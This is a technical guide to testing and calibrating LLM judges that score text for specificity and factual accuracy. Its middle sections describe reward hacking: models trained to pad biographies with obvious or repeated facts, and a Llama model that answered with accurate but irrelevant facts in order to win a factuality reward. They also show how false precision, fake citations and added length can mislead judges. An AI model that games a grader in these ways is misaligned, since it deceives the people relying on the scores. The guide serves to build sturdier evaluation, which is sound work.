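*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of length by lengthening the worse answer in each pair and then cutting it back. With the original answers, which averaged 183 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B chose the worse one 24.9% of the time. When the worse answers were lengthened to 375 tokens, it chose them 58.5% of the time. Cutting them back to 175 tokens lowered the error rate to 24.6%.

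This experiment tested BiasScope, a system that searches for biases no one has listed. A large model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to exploit known biases, and the judge under test compares the two answers and explains its verdict. When the verdict is wrong, the judge explains its reasoning further, and the large model looks for new biases in the explanations. BiasScope adds a new bias to the list if rewriting a separate set of answers to exploit it raises the judge's error rate.

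The system found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven open models, including a preference for unusual information and one for answers that match the wording of a source exactly. Some of these may be chance results, because any rise in errors, however small, counted as a bias. Length also accounts for part of the effect. Rewriting answers with the discovered biases raised Llama's error rate to 46.4%, and cutting them back to about their original length lowered it to 27.9%, though the cuts may also have removed some of the wording that misled the judge.

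Lai and colleagues used ten of the biases to build JudgeBench-Pro, a set of 1,178 difficult pairs. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of them, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 in 20.4%. These error rates aren't typical, because the researchers kept only pairs that another model, Qwen3-32B, had already got wrong in both orders. But the biases came from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and misled much larger ones, so a small model can help find weaknesses in a larger judge.

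Invented references can also make a false answer look well supported. In an example from JudgeBiasBench, an answer cites the "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy (Vol. 4)" to show that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. Adding references to the worse answer and removing them from the better one overturned 3.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, 5.6% of o4-mini's and 28.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The model rubric would count the invented title as a proper name, which would also raise the specificity score. The obvious remedy is to look up each cited work, but this adds a search for every reference and may miss a genuine but obscure report.

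### Training the bias out of a judge

Zhou and colleagues also tried to correct the biases by training. They gave Qwen2.5-7B pairs of answers in which the worse one had the misleading features, and rewarded it for choosing the better one. Its bias sensitivity rate across all 12 biases fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the misleading features lowered it only to 20.7%.

The improvement came with some loss of general ability. On all four general tests of judging, the corrected judge's agreement with the reference labels was 0.7 to 3.7 percentage points lower than that of the version trained without misleading features.

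The corrected judge may also have learned the opposite bias. It was right about 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the rewritten ones. A judge that ignored the added features should do about equally well on both, so this one probably treats them as signs of a bad answer. That would be a serious fault in a project about specificity, because honest texts also contain numbers and references. For most projects, a general-purpose judge whose rate is low to begin with is safer.

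### When the score becomes a target

A score that works well on ordinary texts can fail on texts selected for their scores. Suppose Calder Freight generates ten drafts of an announcement and publishes the one with the highest density. This favors drafts that have a higher density without telling the reader more, even if no one meant to cheat. Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection thousands of times, and a model can learn to get a high reward without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

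The simplest way to raise density is to delete everything except the details:

> Calder Freight, Leeds, northern England, March 2025, about £12 million, 140 people.

This list has the same six details as the original passage in 12 words instead of 29, so its density is 50 details per hundred words instead of 20.7. But the reader can no longer tell whether the £12 million is a cost, a profit or a fine. A limit on the density that counts towards the score would remove the incentive to strip out words. If every text above 20 details per hundred words got the same score, the bare list would gain nothing over the original passage. The limit would also hide differences between texts above it, so it should be higher than the density of nearly all honest texts in a sample.

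### Repeated and trivial facts

The model rubric counts each name once, so repeating "Leeds" doesn't raise the count of details. Factual precision has no rule against repetition. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score.

They tested how far this could go by training two models to write worse biographies. One version of each model learned to state facts that are obviously true of almost anyone. Another learned to repeat easy facts and to list alternatives when it was unsure. The researchers then scored the results with FActScore, with and without a filter called Core:

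| Writer | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2, released in 2019, contains little information about most people, but its obvious statements scored far higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model needs at least one correct fact about a person to repeat.

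Filler can also hide errors. In another experiment, the researchers made about half the supported claims in ordinary biographies false and then added sentences from the specially trained models. With enough filler, the corrupted biographies got a higher FActScore than the originals, but this never happened with Core.

After a program has split the text into claims, and before it checks them, Core first removes overlapping claims. A second model decides whether one claim implies another, and if it does, Core never keeps both. For example, "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" implies that he was a pilot, so a text that makes both claims gets credit for only one.

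Core then decides which claims to keep by giving each a weight for informativeness:

weight = −log P(claim, given what is obviously true).

For biographies, the obvious statements include that the person exists, breathes and is famous. Given these statements, a claim with a 98% chance of being true has a weight of 0.02, using natural logarithms, and one with a 5% chance has a weight of 3.0. Core selects the set of claims with the highest total weight, excluding claims that the obvious statements already imply. In the Collins example, it keeps the full claim with the mission and the year.

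Keeping the fullest claim makes the score stricter. If the text had given the year as 1968, a plain count would give three true claims (that Collins was a pilot, the Command Module Pilot, and the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11) and one false one, a precision of 75%. Core would check only the full claim and give 0%. This stops a writer from getting credit for the safe parts of a guess, but one wrong detail can also remove the credit for several correct ones.

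Core usually has little effect on the scores of ordinary texts. It lowered the score of Mistral's biographies by 4.4 percentage points when FActScore did the checking and by 0.4 when SAFE did. On medical questions, however, the score of ordinary answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. *DnDScore* (2024) applied Core to biographies split into claims in several ways. The scores changed by no more than two percent, except in one case where the score fell by almost four percent. Some duplicates remained when added context had made their wording slightly different.

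A project that counts details can apply the idea without using the full method. If the texts are all about Calder Freight, the rubric can list details every reader already knows, such as the company's name and country, and exclude them from the count. The list takes a few minutes to write, but someone has to update it for each subject.

### True but irrelevant facts

A writer can also add facts that are true and new but irrelevant. The sentence "The M1 motorway runs from London to Leeds" adds two new names to the Calder passage in eight words. It raises the density from 20.7 to 21.6 details per hundred words, and it also raises factual precision if any other claim in the passage was false.

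*Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes a model that learned during training to score well with answers that were detailed and accurate but barely addressed the question. Asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The researchers, most of them at Meta, were training Llama 3.1 8B to give more factual answers. They built a reward with three parts. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them,

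reward = S ÷ (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μW.

The first part is close to factual precision, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over the untrained model's answer and 0 otherwise, which is meant to keep the answer relevant and useful. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

Training with different parts of the reward gave these averages over six sets of questions. The last column is based on GPT-4o's judgments of which answers were better.

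| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
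| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the most accurate answers in the table, with many more supported claims than before training, but GPT-4o preferred these answers least. Someone measuring only specificity and truth would have chosen this version, even though it padded its answers with general facts that had little to do with the question.

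Adding the relevance reward largely solved the problem, until the reward for detail became too large. With precision unchanged, an answer that gives up the relevance reward of 0.1 has to gain the same amount through detail. When λ is 0.1, it can do so by multiplying 1 + S by about 2.7, for example by going from 20 supported claims to 56. When λ is 0.01, it would have to multiply 1 + S by about 22,000, which no answer can do. Anyone combining several scores should do this calculation first, to find out how much padding would make up for an irrelevant answer.

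The relevance check needs another judge, which may also score longer or more concretely worded answers higher. Checking claims during training also took a lot of computing power. The original VeriScore program took about two minutes per answer, and the researchers cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel on 32 high-end graphics processors. No person checked the final answers, and VeriScore measured accuracy in both training and the final test, so some of the gain may reflect quirks in how VeriScore scores answers.

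### Limits on credit for detail

The logarithm in the reward makes each extra supported claim add less than the one before. Going from 5 to 10 supported claims adds 0.61 to log(1 + S), while going from 40 to 45 adds only 0.12. F1@K sets a stricter limit, at K supported claims. Both methods reduce the reward for padding, but also for long answers that contain more useful information.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* penalises excessive length instead, and adds a separate reward for general quality so that answers stay readable. A length penalty is easy to compute and discourages repetition, but on its own it would push a writer towards a bare list of names and figures.

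### False precision

Replacing "about £12 million" with "£12,038,417" makes the depot's cost look better researched, even if the writer invented the last six digits. Under the model rubric, either figure counts as one detail, so the total doesn't change, but the density rises from 20.7 to 22.2 details per hundred words because the exact figure is two words shorter. A holistic score could rise by much more if the judge treats exact figures as a sign of care.

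Comparing totals instead of densities removes the small advantage. To discourage false precision altogether, a project has to check each figure against a source to the precision the text claims. If the source gives only "about £12 million", the verdict on a more precise figure in the text should be "not found". This can penalise a writer who had a better source than the judge, so a person should review such cases before anyone calls the figure invented.

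### Fewer details when only precision counts

Rewarding accuracy alone can make texts less specific, since the safest way to avoid errors is to say less. Early in the work on Llama, the model wrote ten answers to each question, and the researchers trained it on the one with the highest precision. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

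A second method trained the model on pairs of answers, one more precise than the other. To stop the model from learning to write shorter answers, the researchers used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. This kept the number of supported claims at 25.7 and raised precision to 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the untrained model's only 37.8% of the time. The length limit also meant discarding every question that had no suitable pair.

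The table shows that reinforcement learning with precision as the only reward didn't shorten the answers in this way, so the loss of detail isn't inevitable. Counting the supported details separately will reveal any such loss.

### Scoring detail and truth in separate calls

When a judge model gives one overall score in a single call, it also determines how much detail, truth and relevance each count. Evaluators can set these weights themselves by using separate calls: one to list the details without considering whether they are true, one to check each claim against its source, and one to label relevance. A false figure can then raise the specificity score, as it should, without also raising the accuracy score.

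Cao and colleagues used reference labels to learn how much weight to give each of a judge's separate attribute verdicts, and left the judge itself unchanged. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With four judges, they also compared this method, limited to the six most important attributes, with a single prompt that named the same six. The method worked better for three of the judges and about equally well for the fourth. It used both separate calls and learned weights, while the prompt used neither, so the experiment can't show which helped more.

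Judging six attributes in both orders takes 12 calls for each pair of texts, and fitting the weights requires labelled examples from the same kind of text. The method improved all four judges with 256 labelled pairs from each source of data, but with only 32 it improved two and made the other two slightly worse.

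## Testing a judge before relying on its scores

Before using a judge's scores, a project should compare the judge with people on a sample of its own texts. The work goes in this order:

1. Draw a sample that includes rare and hard cases.
2. Have two people mark the details independently.
3. Measure how far they agree, then settle their differences.
4. Measure the judge's precision and recall for each category of detail.
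5. Edit some texts so that the correct change in score is known, and check that the judge's scores change that way.
6. Use the measured error rates to correct any totals.

The sample should exclude any text the rubric's author used while writing the rules, because a rubric revised until it works on twenty texts will look better on those twenty than on others.

### Drawing the sample

A simple random sample may contain too few of the cases that judges get wrong. If one text in fifty spells out its sums of money in words, a random sample of 100 will include about two. It is better to take a fixed number of texts from each of several groups, such as long texts, texts full of figures and texts with almost no details. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used features such as a text's length and the number of names in it to predict which judges would be reliable on that text.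 Judges chosen this way matched human scores better than a fixed panel did, which suggests that a judge's accuracy depends on the text.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) shows that a high score on a poor sample can mean little. The study counted invented references in language models' answers. A program looked up each reference in databases, and a judge with web search checked those the program couldn't confirm. On a first sample of 50 references, this system agreed with Naboulsi's labels on 48, or 96%. But 44 of the references were real, so a system that always answered "real" would have scored 88%.

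Naboulsi then drew 150 references from four groups, with a larger share of fabrications, and labelled them without seeing the system's verdicts. The system found 57 of the 73 fabrications, missed 16, and wrongly flagged 16 other references, so its recall and precision were both 0.78.

The judge's mistakes were mostly false alarms. It was wrong in 12 of the 60 cases where it called a reference fabricated, but in only 2 of the 45 where it overruled the program and called one real. Many of the fabricated references that the system missed never reached the judge because the program had already accepted them as real. Of 20 references accepted this way, 8 were wrongly accepted. When Naboulsi had the judge re-examine 6,852 such references, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 57% to 74% among models trained to follow instructions and prompted for citations.

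A sample limited to the judge's verdicts would have missed that fault. The sample used to test a specificity score should likewise include texts for which the judge returned an empty list and entries that the verbatim check rejected.

Oversampling hard cases distorts the overall average, so the project has to weight each group by its share of the details in the whole collection. Suppose recall is 0.95 on ordinary texts, which contain 90% of all details, and 0.60 on hard ones. If half the details in the sample come from hard texts, recall is about 0.78 in the sample but about 0.92 in the whole collection.

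The number of details in each category matters more than the number of texts. If a judge's recall for sums of money is about 0.90, a sample with 30 sums gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and one with 100 gives about 6.

### Marking the details by hand

The two people should use the same rubric as the judge, copying out each detail and noting its category. They should do this without seeing the judge's list or each other's.

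Kappa suits yes-or-no labels, such as whether a checklist item is present. It doesn't suit lists of details, because correcting for chance requires a count of everything the graders could have marked but didn't, and a text has no fixed number of non-details. The F1 between the two lists avoids the problem:

agreement = 2 × details on both lists ÷ (details on the first list + details on the second).

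If one person marks 50 details, the other marks 46, and 42 are on both lists, agreement is 84/96, or 0.88.

Comparing only the totals would overstate agreement. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) describes a study of Indian rooftop-solar rules in which two annotators agreed on whether to approve an application in 80% of 20 cases, but on the exact set of clauses behind the decision in only 15%. Some of the gap came from notation, such as one annotator writing "4.2" where the other wrote "4(2)". The rest came partly from decisions that several sets of clauses could support.

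Careful preparation can produce much better agreement between annotators. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, which tests whether judges can decide a single rubric item correctly. Each of its 2,458 cases pairs one rubric item with a research report or a coding session log. The researchers removed about 6% of the original items as ambiguous or impossible to verify. They tried out several annotation teams, kept those that were more than 90% accurate, and trained them on their mistakes. Those teams and a separate internal group then labelled every case. Their labels agreed on 90.4% of cases (kappa 0.81), and the researchers settled the disagreements by rechecking the evidence. The work took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per case.

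The list settled in discussion becomes the reference for testing the judge, but the published agreement figure should be the one measured before the discussion. Disagreements also show where the rubric needs another rule. If the author adds one, the judge needs to be tested again on new texts.

### Precision and recall for each category

The next step is to compare the judge's list with the settled one, category by category. These figures are invented:

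| Category | Details people marked | Details the judge listed | On both lists | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 60 | 58 | 57 | 98% | 95% |
| Date or time | 120 | 130 | 114 | 88% | 95% |
| Other quantity | 80 | 52 | 48 | 92% | 60% |
| All three | 260 | 240 | 219 | 91% | 84% |

The judge misses two fifths of the quantities, even though the bottom row looks acceptable. A company that reports staff numbers and tonnages would therefore score too low compared with one that reports sums of money. The extra dates may be phrases such as "last year", which the rubric excludes. Reading the 16 wrong entries would take a few minutes and show whether they are.

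RuVerBench also shows why an overall score is a poor basis for choosing a judge. On research reports, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a balanced accuracy of 89.4% overall and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B had 88.1%, but on items about dates and numbers, Qwen scored 90.6% and Claude 85.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score, 94.7%, about the same as the human annotators' average of 94.5% against the settled labels.

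Peng and colleagues examined the judges' mistakes and found two main kinds: accepting partial evidence as meeting the whole item, and adding requirements that the item didn't contain. For the item "States the month or year of opening", a judge might accept "in the spring" or reject "2025" because the text gives no month. A test set should include cases that could lead to each kind of mistake.

The test should also use the same number of items per call as the real run. Grouping items made little consistent difference on reports averaging 7,100 tokens. On coding logs averaging 49,400 tokens, every judge tested lost accuracy with four or five items in a call, often by more than ten percentage points.

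### Tests with a known answer

Human labels are expensive, but some tests need hardly any. The tester makes one change to a text, predicts which scores should move, and runs the judge on both versions. The table applies this method to the Calder passage, assuming that all five of its checkable claims are true and relevant.

| Change | Details | Details per hundred words | Claims supported | Claims relevant |
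|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20.7 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| "£12 million" becomes "£13 million" | 6 | 20.7 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| "In March 2025" becomes "Recently" | 5 | 18.5 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Add "The Leeds depot employs 140 people." | 6 | 17.1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Add "Mount Everest is 8,849 metres high." | 8 | 22.9 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| List the rubric's categories in another order | 6 | 20.7 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

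Changing a digit should lower the factual precision score and leave the specificity score unchanged. If the specificity score falls, truth is affecting it. Replacing a date with "recently" should lower specificity but not factual precision, because it removes a detail without making anything false.

The repeated fact shouldn't add to the count, but its extra words lower the density. The sentence about Everest should raise the specificity score, because the model rubric ignores relevance, and only the relevance check should flag it. A judge asked which version is the better announcement should choose the one without that sentence. If it doesn't, it may have concreteness bias.

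Reordering the rubric's categories should not change the judge's scores. Each category should keep its original number when it moves, so that results from the two orders can be compared.

One text can give the right result by luck, so the tester should make each change in at least 50 texts and report how often the score moved as expected. Scoring the unedited texts several times first shows how much scores vary by chance.

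Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested methods of scoring factual accuracy on edited answers in *Can We Trust the Judges?*. They took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia, and had a language model write five versions of each answer. The first was a faithful paraphrase, and each later version added more errors. In an answer about American independence, the date changed from 4 July 1776 to 5 August 1776 and then to 5 August 1781, and the last version had the colonies breaking away from Spain.

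Six open models acted as judges, scoring each version against the reference answer. Three other systems split the answer into claims and checked each one against the reference. The researchers measured how well each method ordered the versions with Kendall's correlation, which compares them in pairs:

(pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs.

Here −1 is a perfect result, because scores should fall as errors increase. The judges' results ranged from −0.70 to −0.86, and the claim-splitting systems' results from −0.94 to −0.96. If there are no ties, −0.70 means that 85% of pairs were in the right order, and −0.95 means that 97.5% were.

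Most of these comparisons mix different models, but Llama 3.3 70B appears in both groups. It scored −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 when it split the answers into claims for a small, specialised model to check. That supports checking claims separately, though the experiments date from 2025 and current judges may do better.

The study tested only changes that make an answer less accurate. Gharsallah and colleagues point out that a method can pass such a test and still give higher scores for harmless filler. Earlier research found that adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" raised the scores of some specialised checkers.

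Their edited answers would also need changes before they could test specificity. In the independence example, a single step changes the year and replaces "two days earlier" with "several days earlier". Changing the year makes a detail false, while the vaguer phrase removes one, and either could lower the score. Each test text should contain only one kind of change.

### Catching the error for the right reason

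A judge can detect that an edited text contains an error but misidentify the error. The main experiment by Shah and colleagues shows how to test for this. They asked judges whether an answer cited a document that a newer one had replaced, using 48 replacements among internet technical standards. The publisher's index records which standards replace which, so the researchers didn't have to label the right answers.

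Each replacement produced one wrong answer, which cited the old standard after its replacement, and three correct ones:

- The answer cites the new standard.
- The answer cites the old standard, but the question asks about a date before the replacement.
- The answer cites a different old standard, which a newer one has updated but not replaced.

The correct answers help identify judges that flag anything old. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 wrong answers, about as many as the best judges, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 answers that were correct on the date in question. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced those false alarms to 5.

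The judge had to choose a reason for every complaint from a fixed list. The table gives results out of 48 for judges that saw both standards:

| Judge | Wrong answers caught, any reason | Wrong answers caught, right reason | Answers citing the new standard flagged, any reason | Answers citing the new standard flagged as out of date or not yet published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 46 | 10 | 1 |
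| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 43 | 22 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 | 37 | 19 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 31 | 19 | 0 |

Requiring judges to give the right reason barely changed the number of errors they caught, but it mattered much more for correct answers. If any complaint had counted as a false alarm, three of the judges would have seemed to raise one on about two in five correct answers.

In the solar study, the models caught far fewer planted errors when they had to give the right reason. Qwen 2.5 14B caught 62% if any complaint counted, but 33% if it had to say that the clause was no longer in force. For Gemma 4 26B, the figures were 76% and 24%. Shah and colleagues treat these results as descriptive only, because the answer key failed their own checks. Reviewers accepted just 57% of the supposedly correct answers they examined, and a person applying the right-reason rule agreed with the scoring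 program on 70% of replies, against a target of 95%. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but it is still worth recording what a judge objected to. In a test with planted changes, the judge should get credit only if it quotes the changed detail and identifies what is wrong with it.

The main experiment also tested the effect of incomplete help. Judges received a line from a record of replacements, but for 24 of the wrong answers the researchers had deleted the relevant entry. Gemini caught 23 of these from the texts alone, but only 1 when the record listed the old standard as in force. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude from 17 to 9, and Gemma from 13 to 0. A specificity judge that receives a list of details from a named-entity tagger might similarly overlook whatever the tagger missed. The tester can check for this by deleting known details from the list and seeing whether the judge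 restores them.

### Finding the verdicts that need a person

Even a well-tested judge makes some mistakes, and a project can rarely afford to check every verdict. Self-reported confidence is often a poor guide to which ones to check. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, estimate confidence from the analysis the judge has already written, which requires no further calls to the judge. Their method combines three main signals:

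- The share of the judge's reasoning steps that agree with its final verdict.
- The share of individual claims that fall on the majority side, whether supported or unsupported.
- The share of its quotations that match the source, weighted by length.

A small statistical model, fitted to verdicts that people have labelled, combines these features with simpler ones, such as the length of the analysis and the number of words like "however" and "unclear".

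The most relevant test used GPT-5.4 mini to check details such as dates and quantities in generated text against source documents. The judge was right 83.7% of the time. Sending the least trustworthy 22.9% of its verdicts to a person would have caught 87.7% of the errors, and 97.1% of the remaining verdicts were correct. Across three rubrics on facts and relevance, flagging between 17% and 23% of verdicts caught between 71% and 88% of errors. These figures use the cut-off that performed best, which people starting a new project wouldn't know in advance.

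The method can't detect an error when the judge's reasoning steps are consistent with its verdict. In 59% of the judge's errors on FEVER, a public set of claims with evidence from Wikipedia, at least 80% of the steps agreed with the verdict. Agreement can also be low when the verdict is right. If one claim out of ten is false, a correct verdict of "inaccurate" disagrees with nine of the ten steps.

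Qi and colleagues accept a quotation if about 80% of its words match the source, whereas a specificity project already has a check that requires an exact match. The project can send a text to a person if the check rejected many entries, the judge marked many entries as doubtful, or many digits in the text appear in no quotation.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge checks 1,000 claims and flags 500 as unsupported. On the human-labelled sample, it flagged 90% of the unsupported claims (a true-positive rate of 0.90) and passed 80% of the supported ones (a true-negative rate of 0.80).

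The flagged claims are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

share flagged = true-positive rate × true share + (1 − true-negative rate) × (1 − true share).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (share flagged + true-negative rate − 1) ÷ (true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 1).

If a judge flags 50% of claims as unsupported, and it catches 90% of unsupported claims and correctly passes 80% of supported ones, the estimated true share of unsupported claims is (0.50 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1), or 0.30/0.70, which is about 43%. We can check this with 1,000 claims. The 429 unsupported claims would produce 386 correct flags and the 571 supported ones would produce 114 false alarms, for a total of 500 flags.

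The two rates are estimates from a limited number of labels, and their uncertainty carries over to the result. Let p be the share flagged, t the corrected share, a the true-positive rate and b the true-negative rate. If the judge checks n claims, and the labelled sample has m unsupported and k supported claims, the standard error is approximately

√(p(1 − p)/n + t²a(1 − a)/m + (1 − t)²b(1 − b)/k) ÷ (a + b − 1).

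The first term under the root comes from the claims the judge checked, and the other two come from the labelled sample. Dividing by a + b − 1, here 0.7, widens the interval further. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate:

| Calculation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 50% | 47% to 53% |
| Corrected, with both rates known exactly | 43% | 38% to 47% |
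| Corrected, with rates from 100 unsupported and 100 supported claims | 43% | 34% to 51% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it doesn't contain the corrected estimate. Running the judge on 100,000 claims instead of 1,000 shrinks the margin only from 8.6 percentage points to 7.4. Labelling 400 claims of each kind instead of 100 reduces it to 5.8. The true margins are probably wider, because claims from the same text tend to share errors. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of whole texts accounts for this.

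The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled sample and the full collection. If the judge had flagged only 15% of claims, the formula would give −7%, and a negative result is a warning that the rates may differ. A project that compares two groups, such as large and small companies, should measure the error rates separately for each group. Otherwise, a difference in the judge's errors could look like a difference between the companies.

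Lists of details need another formula, since a text has no countable non-details from which to calculate a true-negative rate. The number of correct entries equals both the number listed times precision and the true number times recall, so

true number = number listed × precision ÷ recall.

If a judge lists 40 details with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.80, the best estimate of the number of details actually in the text is 47.5. This estimate is more reliable when averaged over many texts than for a single text.

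### Rechecking during a long run

A judge that passes its test can still change later. Partway through Naboulsi's run of 31,980 verdicts, the share of references the judge called fabricated rose from 37% to 49%, although the mix of references had barely changed. At the same point, the share of verdicts with no recorded checking rose from 1.6% to 12.9%. Recorded checking later recovered, but the share called fabricated stayed near 50%.

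Naboulsi had the judge repeat 500 of the earlier verdicts with identical prompts, and by a weighted estimate about one in six changed. The study used dated versions of commercial models, so fixing the version doesn't fully prevent such changes, especially if the judge searches the web. The records had no timestamps, so only the order of the output file indicated when the change happened. A simple precaution is to run the same 20 labelled texts through the judge at regular intervals and log the time of every verdict.

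### What to report

Other people can interpret or repeat a specificity score only if the project publishes how it produced the score:

- **Model version and settings.** Give the exact version, the dates of the run and the temperature. If a hosting service hides some settings, as it did for three of the judges in the standards experiment, mention that.
- **Full prompt.** Include the rubric, any examples, the number of items in each call and everything else the judge saw, such as the question or a source document.
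- **Matching rule.** Explain how the program normalised text, what it did with near matches and duplicates, and how many entries it rejected. The rule for comparing the judge's list with the human one belongs here too.
- **Human agreement.** Describe how the project chose the sample and who marked it, and give their agreement before they settled differences. Naboulsi labelled every reference alone, so that study has no such figure.
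- **Error rates.** Give precision and recall for each category with the number of details behind them, and put any corrected rate beside the uncorrected one.
- **Results from a second judge.** Run a model from another company on the same texts and report whether the main conclusion survives. Three of the strongest judges in RuVerBench shared on average only 16% of their errors on research reports, so a second judge can expose many of the first one's mistakes.
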